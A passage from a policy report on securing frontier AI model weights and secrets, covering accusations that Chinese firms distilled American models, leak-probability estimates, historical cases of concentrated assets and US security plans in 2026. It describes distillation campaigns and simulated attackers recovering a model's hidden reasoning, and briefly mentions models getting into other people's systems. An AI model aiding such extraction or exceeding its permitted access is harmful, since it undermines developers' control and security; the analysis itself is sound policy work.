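Chinese officials reject the accusations. The Chinese embassy in the United States called a White House memo on distillation "pure slander" in April, PC Gamer reported. An embassy spokesman dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The same article notes that the agencies allege only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, not that it directed them. Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation.

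Little of the evidence is public. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request details and, in Moonshot's case, a match with the public profiles of senior staff, but it has not published the logs. Outsiders can still test the companies' models. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian-language report, describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That suggests Claude's text was in the training data, but Moonshot could have got it without querying Claude. Developers can buy logs of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), and the web also contains plenty of Claude's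 writing.

American developers compete with the companies they accuse of distillation, so they have an interest in making the accusation, but some support for it comes from China. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as urging Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts", and mentions an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. Large-scale distillation has very probably taken place, but it is much less certain how much of China's progress it explains.

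### Whether distillers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI

In October 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that, according to the sources, tighter defences at Anthropic had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI. Anthropic had said that its new measures cut the data that distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%. If the report is right, the attackers moved to the softer target, as the theory of divided defences predicts.

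The claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models rests on unnamed sources, and nobody has published account records or training data to support it. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no one has publicly confirmed or rebutted the claim since. The Reuters version, published in The Indian Express as *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, does not mention the shift from Anthropic.

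Other evidence bears on the claim indirectly. In November OpenAI reported in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that its simulated attackers had recovered hidden reasoning in an average of 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. Astra was therefore poorly protected when the distillers are supposed to have turned to it. But OpenAI was a target well before that, since it dates one campaign to early July and the agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o. At most, the distillers changed how much they took from each company.

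They may also have turned to Astra simply because it was new and strong. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. To separate the two explanations, an investigator would need to know whether traffic to OpenAI rose when Anthropic tightened its defences or when OpenAI released Astra.

### Several sellers or one

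Having several developers helps a distiller even if none of them is especially careless. If each developer shuts down a campaign after it has extracted 20 billion tokens, a distiller could extract 100 billion from five developers with equally good models. A distiller can also copy the best skills of each model, which the agencies say the Chinese companies try to do.

Developers also have different rules about who can use their models. Anthropic does not sell to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Google allows use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation, and OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its rules, according to the Atlantic Council. The council compares this to the spyware trade, in which vendors set up subsidiaries abroad to get around export controls. A merger would replace these rules with one set.

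Having only one developer would not produce a single seller, though, because developers' models are also available through cloud companies. A distiller can spread its requests among them so that each sees only some of the requests. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud business promises customers not to pass their questions and the models' answers to the models' developers. A sole developer that sold through three clouds would have the same blind spots as today's developers unless it changed those contracts.

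Because a sole developer would have no domestic rival to keep up with, it could also stop selling its best model. That would end all distillation of the model, but no one else could use it.

### How far the copies fall short

Kimi K3, which the agencies say Moonshot trained partly on data from Claude Fable 5, gives some idea of how close a student model can get to its teacher. According to The Insider, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests, including programming, but trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It did much worse than the best American models in the government testers' cyberattack experiments, possibly because those models usually refuse to show outsiders how to carry out such attacks, which leaves a distiller fewer examples to copy. But OpenAI warns that a student trained on harmless programming answers may still learn skills useful for attacks.

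These gaps do not measure what distillation contributed. Researchers would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data to find out, and CNAS points out that no outsider has the ingredients or the hundreds of millions of dollars to do so. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, and lag more on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, since science and programming skills may be easier to extract, but so could a decision by Chinese developers to concentrate on commercially useful skills. Epoch AI's small experiments found that distillation clearly improved scores on particular tests.

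Distillation has limits that weight theft does not. A distiller can copy only a model that answers outsiders, so it cannot start until the model is on sale and cannot copy models that the developer keeps for internal research. It also has to train a student model, which takes chips and time, while someone who steals the weights has the complete model on the first day.

### Secrets in people's heads

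A developer cannot lock its algorithmic secrets in one place as it can its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define these secrets broadly, from ways of preparing training data to techniques that make a finished model cheaper to run. A thief can obtain a single technique by copying the code, stealing a document that describes it, or getting its inventor to explain it.

Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in conversation. Twenty experts at a research workshop said that someone could have leaked the idea behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They judged theft through people and careless procedures highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Limiting outgoing data is one of the better defences for weights, but it can't stop someone from talking. The best-known insider cases, those of the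 convicted Google engineer and the OpenAI engineer accused of recording meetings, also involve documents and conversations rather than weights.

A stolen training method can be worth more than a stolen model because the thief can use it in every later model. Better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. A country whose methods were a year behind the leader's would therefore gain about as much from stealing all of them as from tripling its chips. But it would still need chips, data and skilled engineers to train a model. A criminal gang could do little with a training method except sell it.

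The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means each person learns only what the job requires. It matters more than the number of developers. The table again uses an assumed 0.1% chance per year that each person who knows an idea will pass it to a foreign service.

| Who knows the idea | People | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One team at one company | 20 | 2.0% |
| Similar teams at five companies, after staff have moved between them | 100 | 9.5% |
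| Everyone in a merged project | 1,000 | 63.2% |
| One team in a merged project with strict compartments | 20 | 2.0% |

Staff often move between companies. By May 2025 only three of the 14 people who wrote Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama model still worked there, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 120*. Other employers were especially keen to hire from this one famous team, so the figure probably overstates how quickly researchers leave. Even so, with several rival companies, an idea that began in a team of 20 can soon be known to many more people, working under different employers' security rules.

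A merged project would close off that route, because its researchers would have no domestic rival to join. Some might still leave for a foreign developer or a university, particularly if the project imposed the restrictions on travel and contacts that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect at the highest security levels. If the project let all its researchers share ideas freely, it would probably leak more than the separate companies did. Separating researchers into strict compartments would prevent this, but would give up part of the benefit of pooling them.

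One large project would probably have to keep its teams apart to leak fewer ideas than several small ones. Separate companies can also keep their teams apart, but this works less well when employees keep leaving for competitors.

### What is left for weight security

A rival that can use distillation and stolen ideas stays closer behind the leader, so it gains less from stealing a model. By the earlier estimate for China, a theft is worth about 26 point-months with distillation and 106 without it. If merging five developers cut the chance of a theft from 22.6% to 5% a year, the merger would save an average of 4.6 point-months a year with distillation and 18.6 without it. While distillation is cheap, the choice between few holders and many therefore matters about a quarter as much as it would without distillation.

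This calculation applies to a rival state that can train its own models. A gang usually can't, so it gets distilled abilities only when a company such as Moonshot publishes a model that has them. Keeping weights secret still delays the gang, especially in getting abilities that published models lack. Neither distillation nor a stolen method lets a state immediately use a finished but unreleased model, so guarding the weights of such models is still worthwhile even while released ones are easy to imitate.

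Recent figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that American developers might be able to stop distillation. A developer that restricts access to its model's answers needs to protect its weights better at the same time, because they become worth more to steal. This protection would matter most for a sole developer that stopped selling its best model, because a foreign state could then copy that model only through its weights or the developer's staff.

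## Other assets guarded by keeping them in few places

Nobody can yet check the arguments about AI weights against a public record of thefts, but governments and companies have long guarded other assets by keeping them in few places. Well-documented cases involve nuclear material, smallpox virus, the design of the first atomic bombs, and large stores of data and money. A thief has to carry plutonium away, but can copy a bomb design and leave the original in place.

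### Nuclear material

In 2007 the US Department of Energy kept enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a weapon at each of ten sites in eight states. *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, gives the department's cost forecasts for two of them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California would spend $464 million over eight years to secure and store its material, or $58 million a year. Keeping plutonium at Hanford, a former weapons plant in Washington State, would cost more than $800 million up to 2018, or roughly $70 million a year.

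The department planned to gather the material at five sites and clear five others. If the sites to be cleared cost about as much as these two, the department would save around $320 million a year, minus any added costs at the sites receiving the material. This figure is a forecast of avoidable costs.

Moving the material was slow. The department set up a committee in 2005 to plan the moves, but two years later the committee had drafted only two of eight plans. GAO blamed changes in the committee's leadership, doubt about who could approve the plans, and a lack of data at the start on how much material each site held. The department wanted to send surplus plutonium to its Savannah River Site in South Carolina. GAO's earlier review, *Securing U.S. Nuclear Materials*, reported that about a fifth of Hanford's plutonium was in 12-foot fuel rods, while Savannah River had planned for standard containers.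 New security requirements had also ruled out one of the buildings meant for storage. Until it solved these problems, the department had to keep paying for guards at Hanford.

Getting rid of material can also cost a lot before it saves any money. The department expected to spend $433 million, including security, on adapting a building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to make one type of uranium safe for disposal. That sum would have paid for more than seven years of guarding Livermore.

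Congressional staff said that building inside the most closely guarded nuclear zones costs four to six times as much as building outside them, according to the construction magazine ENR. Nevo's estimate for SL5 data centres lacks this kind of comparison with an ordinary building. But the nuclear figure is probably too high for a data centre, because nuclear buildings also need heavy shielding and special safety systems.

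Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, has made the best-known case for having fewer sites. *Consolidation* (Bunn and Harrell, 2012) argues that a country with fewer places to protect can protect them better for less money, and that the only way to end the risk of theft at a site is to remove the material. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn et al., 2016) adds that a building with 100 tons of bomb material is about as risky as one with ten, because thieves could not carry off even ten. Closing a site removes a group of insiders and a chance for a mistake, so the report measures progress by the number of sites emptied rather than the tons moved.

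The argument about insiders and mistakes applies directly to model weights, and it is why 30 sites add more risk than ten, whoever owns them. The argument about tons applies less well. A thief who can carry 50 kilograms of plutonium gets no more from a full vault than from a half-empty one, so storing plutonium in one place hardly makes it a better target. But a merged AI project that pools its chips may have a better model than any of its predecessors had, and a thief who copies the file gets all of it. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence for having few copies of a model than for having few developers.

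GAO's figures are also more useful for understanding costs than attackers. GAO was worried about a possible terrorist attack on the sites, but its figures cannot show whether having fewer sites would have led to more attempted attacks on each.

### Smallpox virus

Smallpox virus is more like a computer file than plutonium is, because someone who takes a tiny sample can grow more while the laboratory still has its own stock.

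In 1975 the World Health Organization (WHO) was close to eradicating smallpox but did not know which laboratories had the virus. It wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 laboratories, and found 75 that held stocks. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, a history of the campaign, describes how WHO asked them to destroy the virus or send it to one of a few approved centres. Most had kept it only to compare with suspicious samples, and by July 1977, 57 of the 75 had given it up.

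In August and September 1978, a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England infected two people and killed one, ten months after the last known natural case. More than three quarters of the reduction to two repositories had already happened by then, although people often credit it to this accident. The accident did persuade laboratories that had held out, and the number holding the virus fell from 13 at the end of 1978 to seven a year later. *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy* (Arita and Breman, 1979) called the remaining stocks a real danger to eradication and reported a target of no more than four laboratories by 1980. WHO reached four at the end of 1981. Since the end of 1983, only two places have had WHO approval to keep the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Russia.

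Owners may give up a copy if they get a substitute that meets their needs. South Africa's National Institute for Virology, one of the final holdouts, had not used its strains for years, but the country was politically isolated, and its officials feared that without the virus they could not diagnose a suspected case. They destroyed the stocks in December 1983, after a British researcher had supplied cloned fragments of the virus's DNA that were safe to handle and good enough for comparison, according to *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the same history. An interface to a model can be a similar substitute for a customer who asks for its weights.

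Concentration also allowed stricter security at the places that remained. The Atlanta and Moscow centres each built a new high-security laboratory, and research on the live virus stopped during the more than three years of construction and testing. The American and Soviet governments kept funding the buildings and staff despite the expense. WHO inspectors found that such laboratories sometimes had problems even when their staff were highly trained. WHO still inspects both repositories every two years.

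Inspectors could not visit undeclared stocks of the smallpox virus. The Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* explains that WHO had no power to check whether countries had really given up the virus and relied on their good faith. Several laboratories honestly told WHO that they had none and later found some in their freezers. In 1979 forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania.

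The best-known case came much later, on 1 July 2014, when a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist found 327 sealed vials in 12 cardboard boxes. He was clearing a cold storage room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus near Washington before his laboratory moved. Six of the vials were labelled as smallpox virus, and tests confirmed that they held it. The labels dated from between 1946 and 1964, so the vials were older than the building, which opened in 1968.

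Officials had missed at least two chances to find the vials. FDA (2016) admitted that it had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, when smallpox was declared eradicated, or in 2003, when a new American programme required laboratories to register dangerous germs. Bernard's *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*, an outside review for NIH, found that several groups shared the cold room and nobody was responsible for its contents. Neither this review nor the earlier ones could find out who had owned the vials or how they had got there. The panel saw no sign of malice, and nobody had come to harm.

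For 30 years, the official number of places with smallpox virus was two, but the true number was at least three. If each official repository had a 0.1% chance a year of losing a sample and the cold room had a 5% chance, the total risk would be about 5.2% a year, but anyone who relied on the official count would put it at 0.2%. Spending more on security in Atlanta and Moscow would hardly have reduced the total.

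An AI developer can search more easily than a biologist, because a program can look for a known file on every machine it can reach. The program would still miss a compressed copy or a disk in a drawer. The developer also needs one person responsible for each shared storage system. After 2014, the FDA made the same rule for its freezers.

None of these failures involved a thief, so smallpox offers little evidence on whether two famous repositories attract more attacks than 75 obscure ones. It does offer another warning about assets that are mainly information. In the 1980s biologists began storing copies of the virus's DNA in harmless bacteria, and the history predicted that someone could, with considerable effort, rebuild the virus from such fragments. Guarding the last vials does not help against a person who has the sequence and the skill, just as guarding weights does not help against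 a rival who has the training methods and the chips.

### The Manhattan Project

The wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, the usual model for a single national AI project, was among the most secretive of its time. Workers learned only what their own jobs required, officials hid the budget and the purpose of the sites, and few members of Congress knew about it. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites the project's own history, according to which counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which secret information had reached unauthorised people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks were probably careless talk, and their number shows how hard it is to keep a secret among so many people.

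The worst leaks came from people the project trusted. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He told the Soviet Union how to set off a plutonium bomb by implosion, squeezing the plutonium with ordinary explosives until it detonates. He also passed on a sketch of the bomb showing its parts and important dimensions, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which draws on the work of the historian David Holloway.

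Los Alamos National Laboratory lists two other known spies, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. Hall, a young physicist, offered to spy for the Soviet Union in November 1944. His material was less detailed than Fuchs's, but it let Soviet scientists check what Fuchs had told them, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. A second source is useful to a spy agency because the first may be lying.

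Soviet intelligence first drew up a list of Americans to approach but failed for several years to recruit any of them, the historian John Earl Haynes recounts on the Nuclear Museum's website. It did have agents in the British atomic programme. President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill had partly merged the two countries' programmes and agreed to exchange information, so for a couple of years Moscow learned about the American project mainly through Britain. Fuchs had begun spying there before he came to Los Alamos. The AI equivalent would be a cleared employee of a partner organisation with access to the main site.

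This fits the theory that attackers move to the least protected way in, but it only partly fits the contest model of state espionage. As the model predicts, the Soviet Union made a great effort to reach the one project that mattered, but its best sources were volunteers whom it spent little to find. A 1994 article from the Federation of American Scientists suggests that some atomic spies may have wanted to create a balance of power quickly because they feared what the West might do with a monopoly. If so, concentration gave them their motive. A sole AI leader might likewise have employees who would never help one company against another but would leak a model to end a monopoly. The contest formula omits such motives because it counts only the attacker's money.

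Historians disagree about how much time the theft saved the Soviet programme. Holloway thinks it saved months or even years, and the 1994 article mentions estimates of about two years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test, so on the two-year estimate the spies cut the American lead from about six years to four. These estimates can't be tested, and Soviet scientists might have solved some of the same problems faster than expected without the spies.

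The Manhattan Project spies stole knowledge of how to build the bomb, which resembles an AI developer's algorithmic secrets much more than its weights. Soviet engineers still had to build reactors, make plutonium and assemble a weapon, which took years. A thief who copied a model's weights would skip the equivalent work. The Manhattan Project kept much of its lead despite the spies because nobody could copy the finished bomb, and an AI project could not count on the same protection.

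The American government also learned of the losses late. Fuchs confessed in 1950. The FBI found out about Hall in the early 1950s but dropped the case, because a trial would have revealed that the United States was reading old Soviet messages. A fourth spy at Los Alamos, an engineer called Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden for 70 years, until Haynes and another historian, Harvey Klehr, identified him, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Officials who judged the project's security in 1946 by the spies they had caught would have greatly overestimated it.

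### Personnel files, signing keys and cryptocurrency

The theft of American personnel records is closer to model theft, since the attackers copied files. The US Office of Personnel Management ran background checks for most federal agencies and kept the results together. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had taken the records of about 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China. The files included details of people's finances, families and foreign contacts, which a spy service could use for decades. The hackers had copied them months before anyone noticed. Separate agencies might each have had weaker defences, but a thief would have had to break into many of them to collect the same files.

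A very small secret can control access to a large amount of data. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a short string of data that proves a login is genuine, to forge access to email accounts. They read messages at more than 20 organisations, including the US State Department, whose staff spotted the intrusion in their own logs. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers got the key, but the forged logins stopped working once it cancelled the key. If an AI developer's encryption key leaks, cancelling it can protect the model weights only if the thief has not yet used it to decrypt them.

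Cryptocurrency exchanges provide the longest public record of thefts from concentrated stores, because every transfer appears on a public ledger. An exchange keeps its customers' coins in digital wallets that it controls, and anyone who can make a wallet send its coins can steal them.

In February 2025 thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The coins were in a "cold" wallet, which exchanges normally keep offline for safety. The attackers got in through software from a supplier, SafeWallet, and the FBI blamed North Korea. In October 2026 Binance, the largest exchange, reported a breach with an estimated impact of $6.3 billion, the biggest crypto theft so far, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hack 2026* (2026). Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack* reports that early findings suggest it began with one engineer's laptop. TRM Labs, a company that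 traces cryptocurrency, attributed it to the same North Korean group. Suppliers and employees' computers are weak points for AI developers too.

The breach at Binance did not empty its concentrated store. The Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Největší krádež v historii kryptoměn* gives the company's holdings as $162.8 billion at its last annual report, so the thieves got about 4%. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes. A strict hourly limit on withdrawals would have reduced the loss, much as a cap on outgoing data slows the theft of weights. But unlike a thief who gets 4% of the coins, a thief who gets one copy of a model has its full value, however well the other copies are guarded.

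Mt. Gox, a Japanese exchange that once handled 80% of the world's bitcoin trade, did much worse. It reported about 850,000 bitcoins missing, which had disappeared between 2011 and 2014, and went bankrupt. Each exchange was the largest of its time, so the difference in outcome probably had more to do with how they divided and watched their wallets than with their size.

The Mt. Gox losses also show that an owner can fail to notice a theft even when the stolen thing is gone. Shortly after the bankruptcy, the company found around 200,000 of the bitcoins in an old wallet it had overlooked. A well-run exchange notices a theft much sooner, and investigators can follow the coins. Binance said it had worked with partners to freeze the affected assets and had located about $3 billion of them. In 2021 hackers returned almost everything they had taken from another network, Poly. Neither freezing nor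 returning the stolen asset works as a remedy when that asset is a copied file.

TRM Labs counted about $2.9 billion stolen in some 150 attacks on exchanges and other crypto services in 2025. One large exchange, Bybit, accounts for slightly more than half of that. The other attacks took about $1.4 billion in total, or less than $10 million each on average. These figures do not settle whether a few large stores are safer than many small ones, because they do not show how much money each kind of holder was keeping.

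### Copying, detection and value

The table sets these assets beside a model's weights.

| Asset | Owner still has it after a theft | When the owner learned of a loss | What one theft yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | No | At the next count, if the records are good | What the thieves can carry |
| Smallpox virus | Yes | Found forgotten stocks after decades | Enough to grow more |
| Bomb design | Yes | After years, in one case 70 | A method that still needs factories |
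| Personnel records | Yes | After months | Every file within reach |
| Cryptocurrency | No | Within hours, or years at Mt. Gox | The contents of the wallets reached |
| Model weights | Yes | Perhaps never | The complete model |

The case for keeping an asset in few places is stronger if a thief can copy it, provided the owner knows where all the copies are. An owner of plutonium or coins can count the stock and start a search if any is missing. Copying a design, a virus or a model leaves no such shortfall, so its owner has to watch the ways it could leave, which is easier with two sites than with 30.

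Slow detection does the most damage in a concentrated project, because a well-placed spy can see all of the work before being caught. If the work were divided among several developers, a foreign service would at least need several spies. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union needed only a few good sources to follow the whole American atomic programme.

How much a thief gains from one theft depends on whether the asset can be divided. Customers who spread their coins evenly over ten exchanges lose a tenth if one fails. Spreading nearly equal models over ten developers doesn't limit the loss in this way, because a thief needs only one of them, and it adds places to break into.

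Nuclear material and smallpox, the two clearest successes, were also easier to give up than copies of model weights would be. The Department of Energy no longer needed about 50 tons of its plutonium, and most laboratories had no use for smallpox virus once the disease had gone. Even so, WHO needed eight years to reduce the number of laboratories holding the virus from 75 to two. Each data centre that runs a popular model earns money, so a government that asked a developer to close half of them would be asking for much more than WHO did.

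## Security services shared between developers or provided by a government

A country can have one body provide security for several AI companies while each company keeps training its own models. That body could vet the companies' staff, warn them about spies or run the buildings that hold their model weights. Hadshar and Davidson opposed a merger mainly because it would concentrate power, so shared security would suit them well if it worked.

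### What developers can share

Shared security can mean anything from a common rulebook to government agents inside a company's network. The table lists the main forms.

| Form | Who does the work | What a thief gains by breaking into the shared body |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standard | Each developer | Perhaps audit reports that list weaknesses |
| Shared threat intelligence | Developers and agencies swap warnings | Knowledge of which break-in methods defenders have noticed |
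| Government vetting and counterintelligence | An agency | Files on the people with access |
| Common secure data centre | Whoever runs the site | Possibly the weights of every tenant |
| Direct protection | An agency's own specialists | Whatever access those specialists have |

A security standard can improve security at the least secure model holder, though it adds no skill or money. Threat intelligence is easy to share because sending a warning to five companies takes about as much effort as sending it to one. Sharing vetting and secure buildings spreads large fixed costs that would otherwise favour a merger. Direct protection by a government agency gives a developer the most help, but it also gives the agency the most access.

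### American plans in late 2026

Nevo's plan for a national sprint to SL5, published by IFP, uses nearly all of these forms. The sprint would take two to three years, and the White House would coordinate the agencies. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, would help developers audit their code. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, would help design staff screening, for which IFP sees a precedent in the nuclear power regulator's rules. Four times a year, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' logins.

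The government would own the plan's data centres, and companies would help run them, as they do at the national laboratories. Small pilot sites would come first. They would run finished models for government users and, in an emergency, house a model that was found to be dangerous only after training.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing centre for AI security, led by the Department of Homeland Security, and technical standards for high-security AI data centres that the military and intelligence agencies would use. Neither was mainly meant to protect developers' weights. The centre was to serve critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

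In 2026 the administration set up a similar exchange called Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the defence department run it, and AI developers and infrastructure operators use it to report and repair software flaws that AI models have found, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The White House cyber director said that developers of open-source models could take part (The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). Gold Eagle could help protect weights indirectly, because repairing a flaw in a library like LiteLLM removes that weakness at every company that uses it. But the exchange covers only software flaws, so a developer that caught a spy would have to warn the others some other way.

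Companies also need legal protection to share such warnings. A 2015 law shields them from some lawsuits when they pass on signs of an attack, and it was due to lapse on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

Gold Eagle came out of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The order also directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set a classified threshold for the most capable models and design a voluntary review of them (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Under the resulting framework, developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Officials would keep it in a high-security environment and log all access. If the handover includes the model's weights, each review creates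 another copy at another site, even if that site is well secured.

CAISI, the government centre that tested DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, changed its name to CAISSI in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's work as voluntary agreements, guidelines and tests of what models can do. The centre has no role in guarding anyone's weights.

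Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026: Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, they promised outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks, and the accord appears to have no legal force. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The published milestones mostly concern models that get into other people's systems, which was the problem that summer. An auditor who checks whether agents stay inside their limits will examine some of the same logs and access rules that protect weights, but might never check who can copy the weights.

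The accord also leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. A shared standard that binds developers but not the companies hosting their models would leave many copies of those models uncovered.

On 4 October Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to send him recommendations. Its charter keeps industry mainly responsible for managing AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Clayton has been somewhat firmer in public, saying the government must be "the cop on the beat", and the task force is considering whether to make developers report incidents (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). His deputy Scott Kupor wants government officials to be able to check private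 auditors' findings (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). At a meeting on 12 November members discussed national standards for how developers report incidents and share cybersecurity information, but they had not adopted any.

Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA was not part of the project. CISA has the most experience working with private companies on security, and IFP's plan depends on it to screen staff and control access. The agency lost about a third of its workforce in 2025.

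Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton on 13 October to ask for a national response built on standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI. They wanted CAISSI to have the budget and experts it needs, and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). A second letter in November warned that the government could not rely on individual companies for a problem that affects the whole digital economy. Both letters are mainly about attacks by AI rather than theft of AI models.

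Counterintelligence is further along because it doesn't require a new organization. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November, with the FBI among its members. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the task force's aim of protecting America's lead "against compromise" and lists foreign states among the task force's targets. Prosecutors can punish spies and may deter others, but they usually act after the theft.

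Developers have asked the US government for help. In March 2025 Anthropic urged it to work with industry to strengthen security at frontier laboratories, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. OpenAI argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the government has classified intelligence and secure computing environments that no company can replicate. Up to December 2026, American policy offered developers rather little of either and consisted mostly of tests, exchanges of information and promises.

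### Europe, Britain and an international project

The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest legal duty. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure adequately, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that do not up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. The 2025 code of practice that explains this duty mentions insiders and non-state outside attackers. That is roughly SL3, so a developer could follow the code and still be easy for an intelligence agency to steal from. California's weaker rule requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights but sets no minimum level of protection.

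Britain relies on advice and research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and a sister body for physical and personnel security publish free guidance on foreign spying for technology companies. The AI Security Institute tests models. In 2024 the government put about £8 million into a new laboratory for AI security research. Few frontier models are based in Britain, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

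Several governments could also share the defence of a single project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding countries led by the United States. The project would encrypt the weights and give each country a part. Nobody could decrypt them unless at least six of the nine founders agreed. The main purpose is to stop the United States from taking the model for itself, but the arrangement also makes a stored model hard to steal.

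Suppose each of the nine countries had a 20% chance a year of a spy stealing what it held. If each held a full copy of the file, the chance of at least one theft would be 87%. If each held one part and a thief needed six, the chance of the file being stolen would be 0.3%. Splitting the file makes it more vulnerable to sabotage, however. If a saboteur had a 20% chance of destroying each part and nobody kept backups, there would be an 8.6% chance of losing four or more parts, leaving too few to open the file.

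Splitting protects the weights only in storage, not in the data centres that run the model. Forethought proposes placing half of those data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The note lists the larger number of actors as a possible security weakness compared with a purely American project.

### Whether a government could protect five developers

When readers of the 2024 Forethought note objected that several projects would never be as secure as one, Rose Hadshar replied that she expected the US government to be able to bring two to five projects to SL4 and "maybe SL5". She also argued that several projects only have to be secure enough, not as secure as a single one, though she admitted that it is hard to work out how much security is enough.

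The benefit of government help depends heavily on how many developers receive it. If five developers each have an independent 5% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 22.6%. If government help cuts a developer's risk to 1%, helping all five lowers that chance to 4.9%, about the same as for a single project at 5%. Helping only two lowers it to 16%.

Hadshar's estimate is a judgement she gave in a comment thread without a calculation. One objection is that nobody has shown that a developer that trains and sells models can reach SL5, so multiplying it by five may be premature. Another is the number of staff needed. Quarterly attacks on five developers, as IFP proposes, would make 20 exercises a year. If each exercise kept 20 specialists busy for six weeks, the agencies would need about 50 people full time, which they could probably find. Watching five companies' networks day and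 night and investigating their staff would take far more people.

A company in a close race may also decline protection that slows its research. A government could make such measures compulsory for all domestic developers at once, so that none gained an advantage over the others by refusing, but it could not impose them on foreign rivals.

### Shared security for defence contractors and the public

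Defence contractors are the closest existing parallel to frontier AI developers. They are private and compete with one another, and foreign states want their secrets. The NSA offers them free services, including a filter that stops their computers from contacting known malicious addresses, scans of their internet-facing systems for weak points, and intelligence it does not publish. Any company with a defence contract qualifies. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, so they were eligible.

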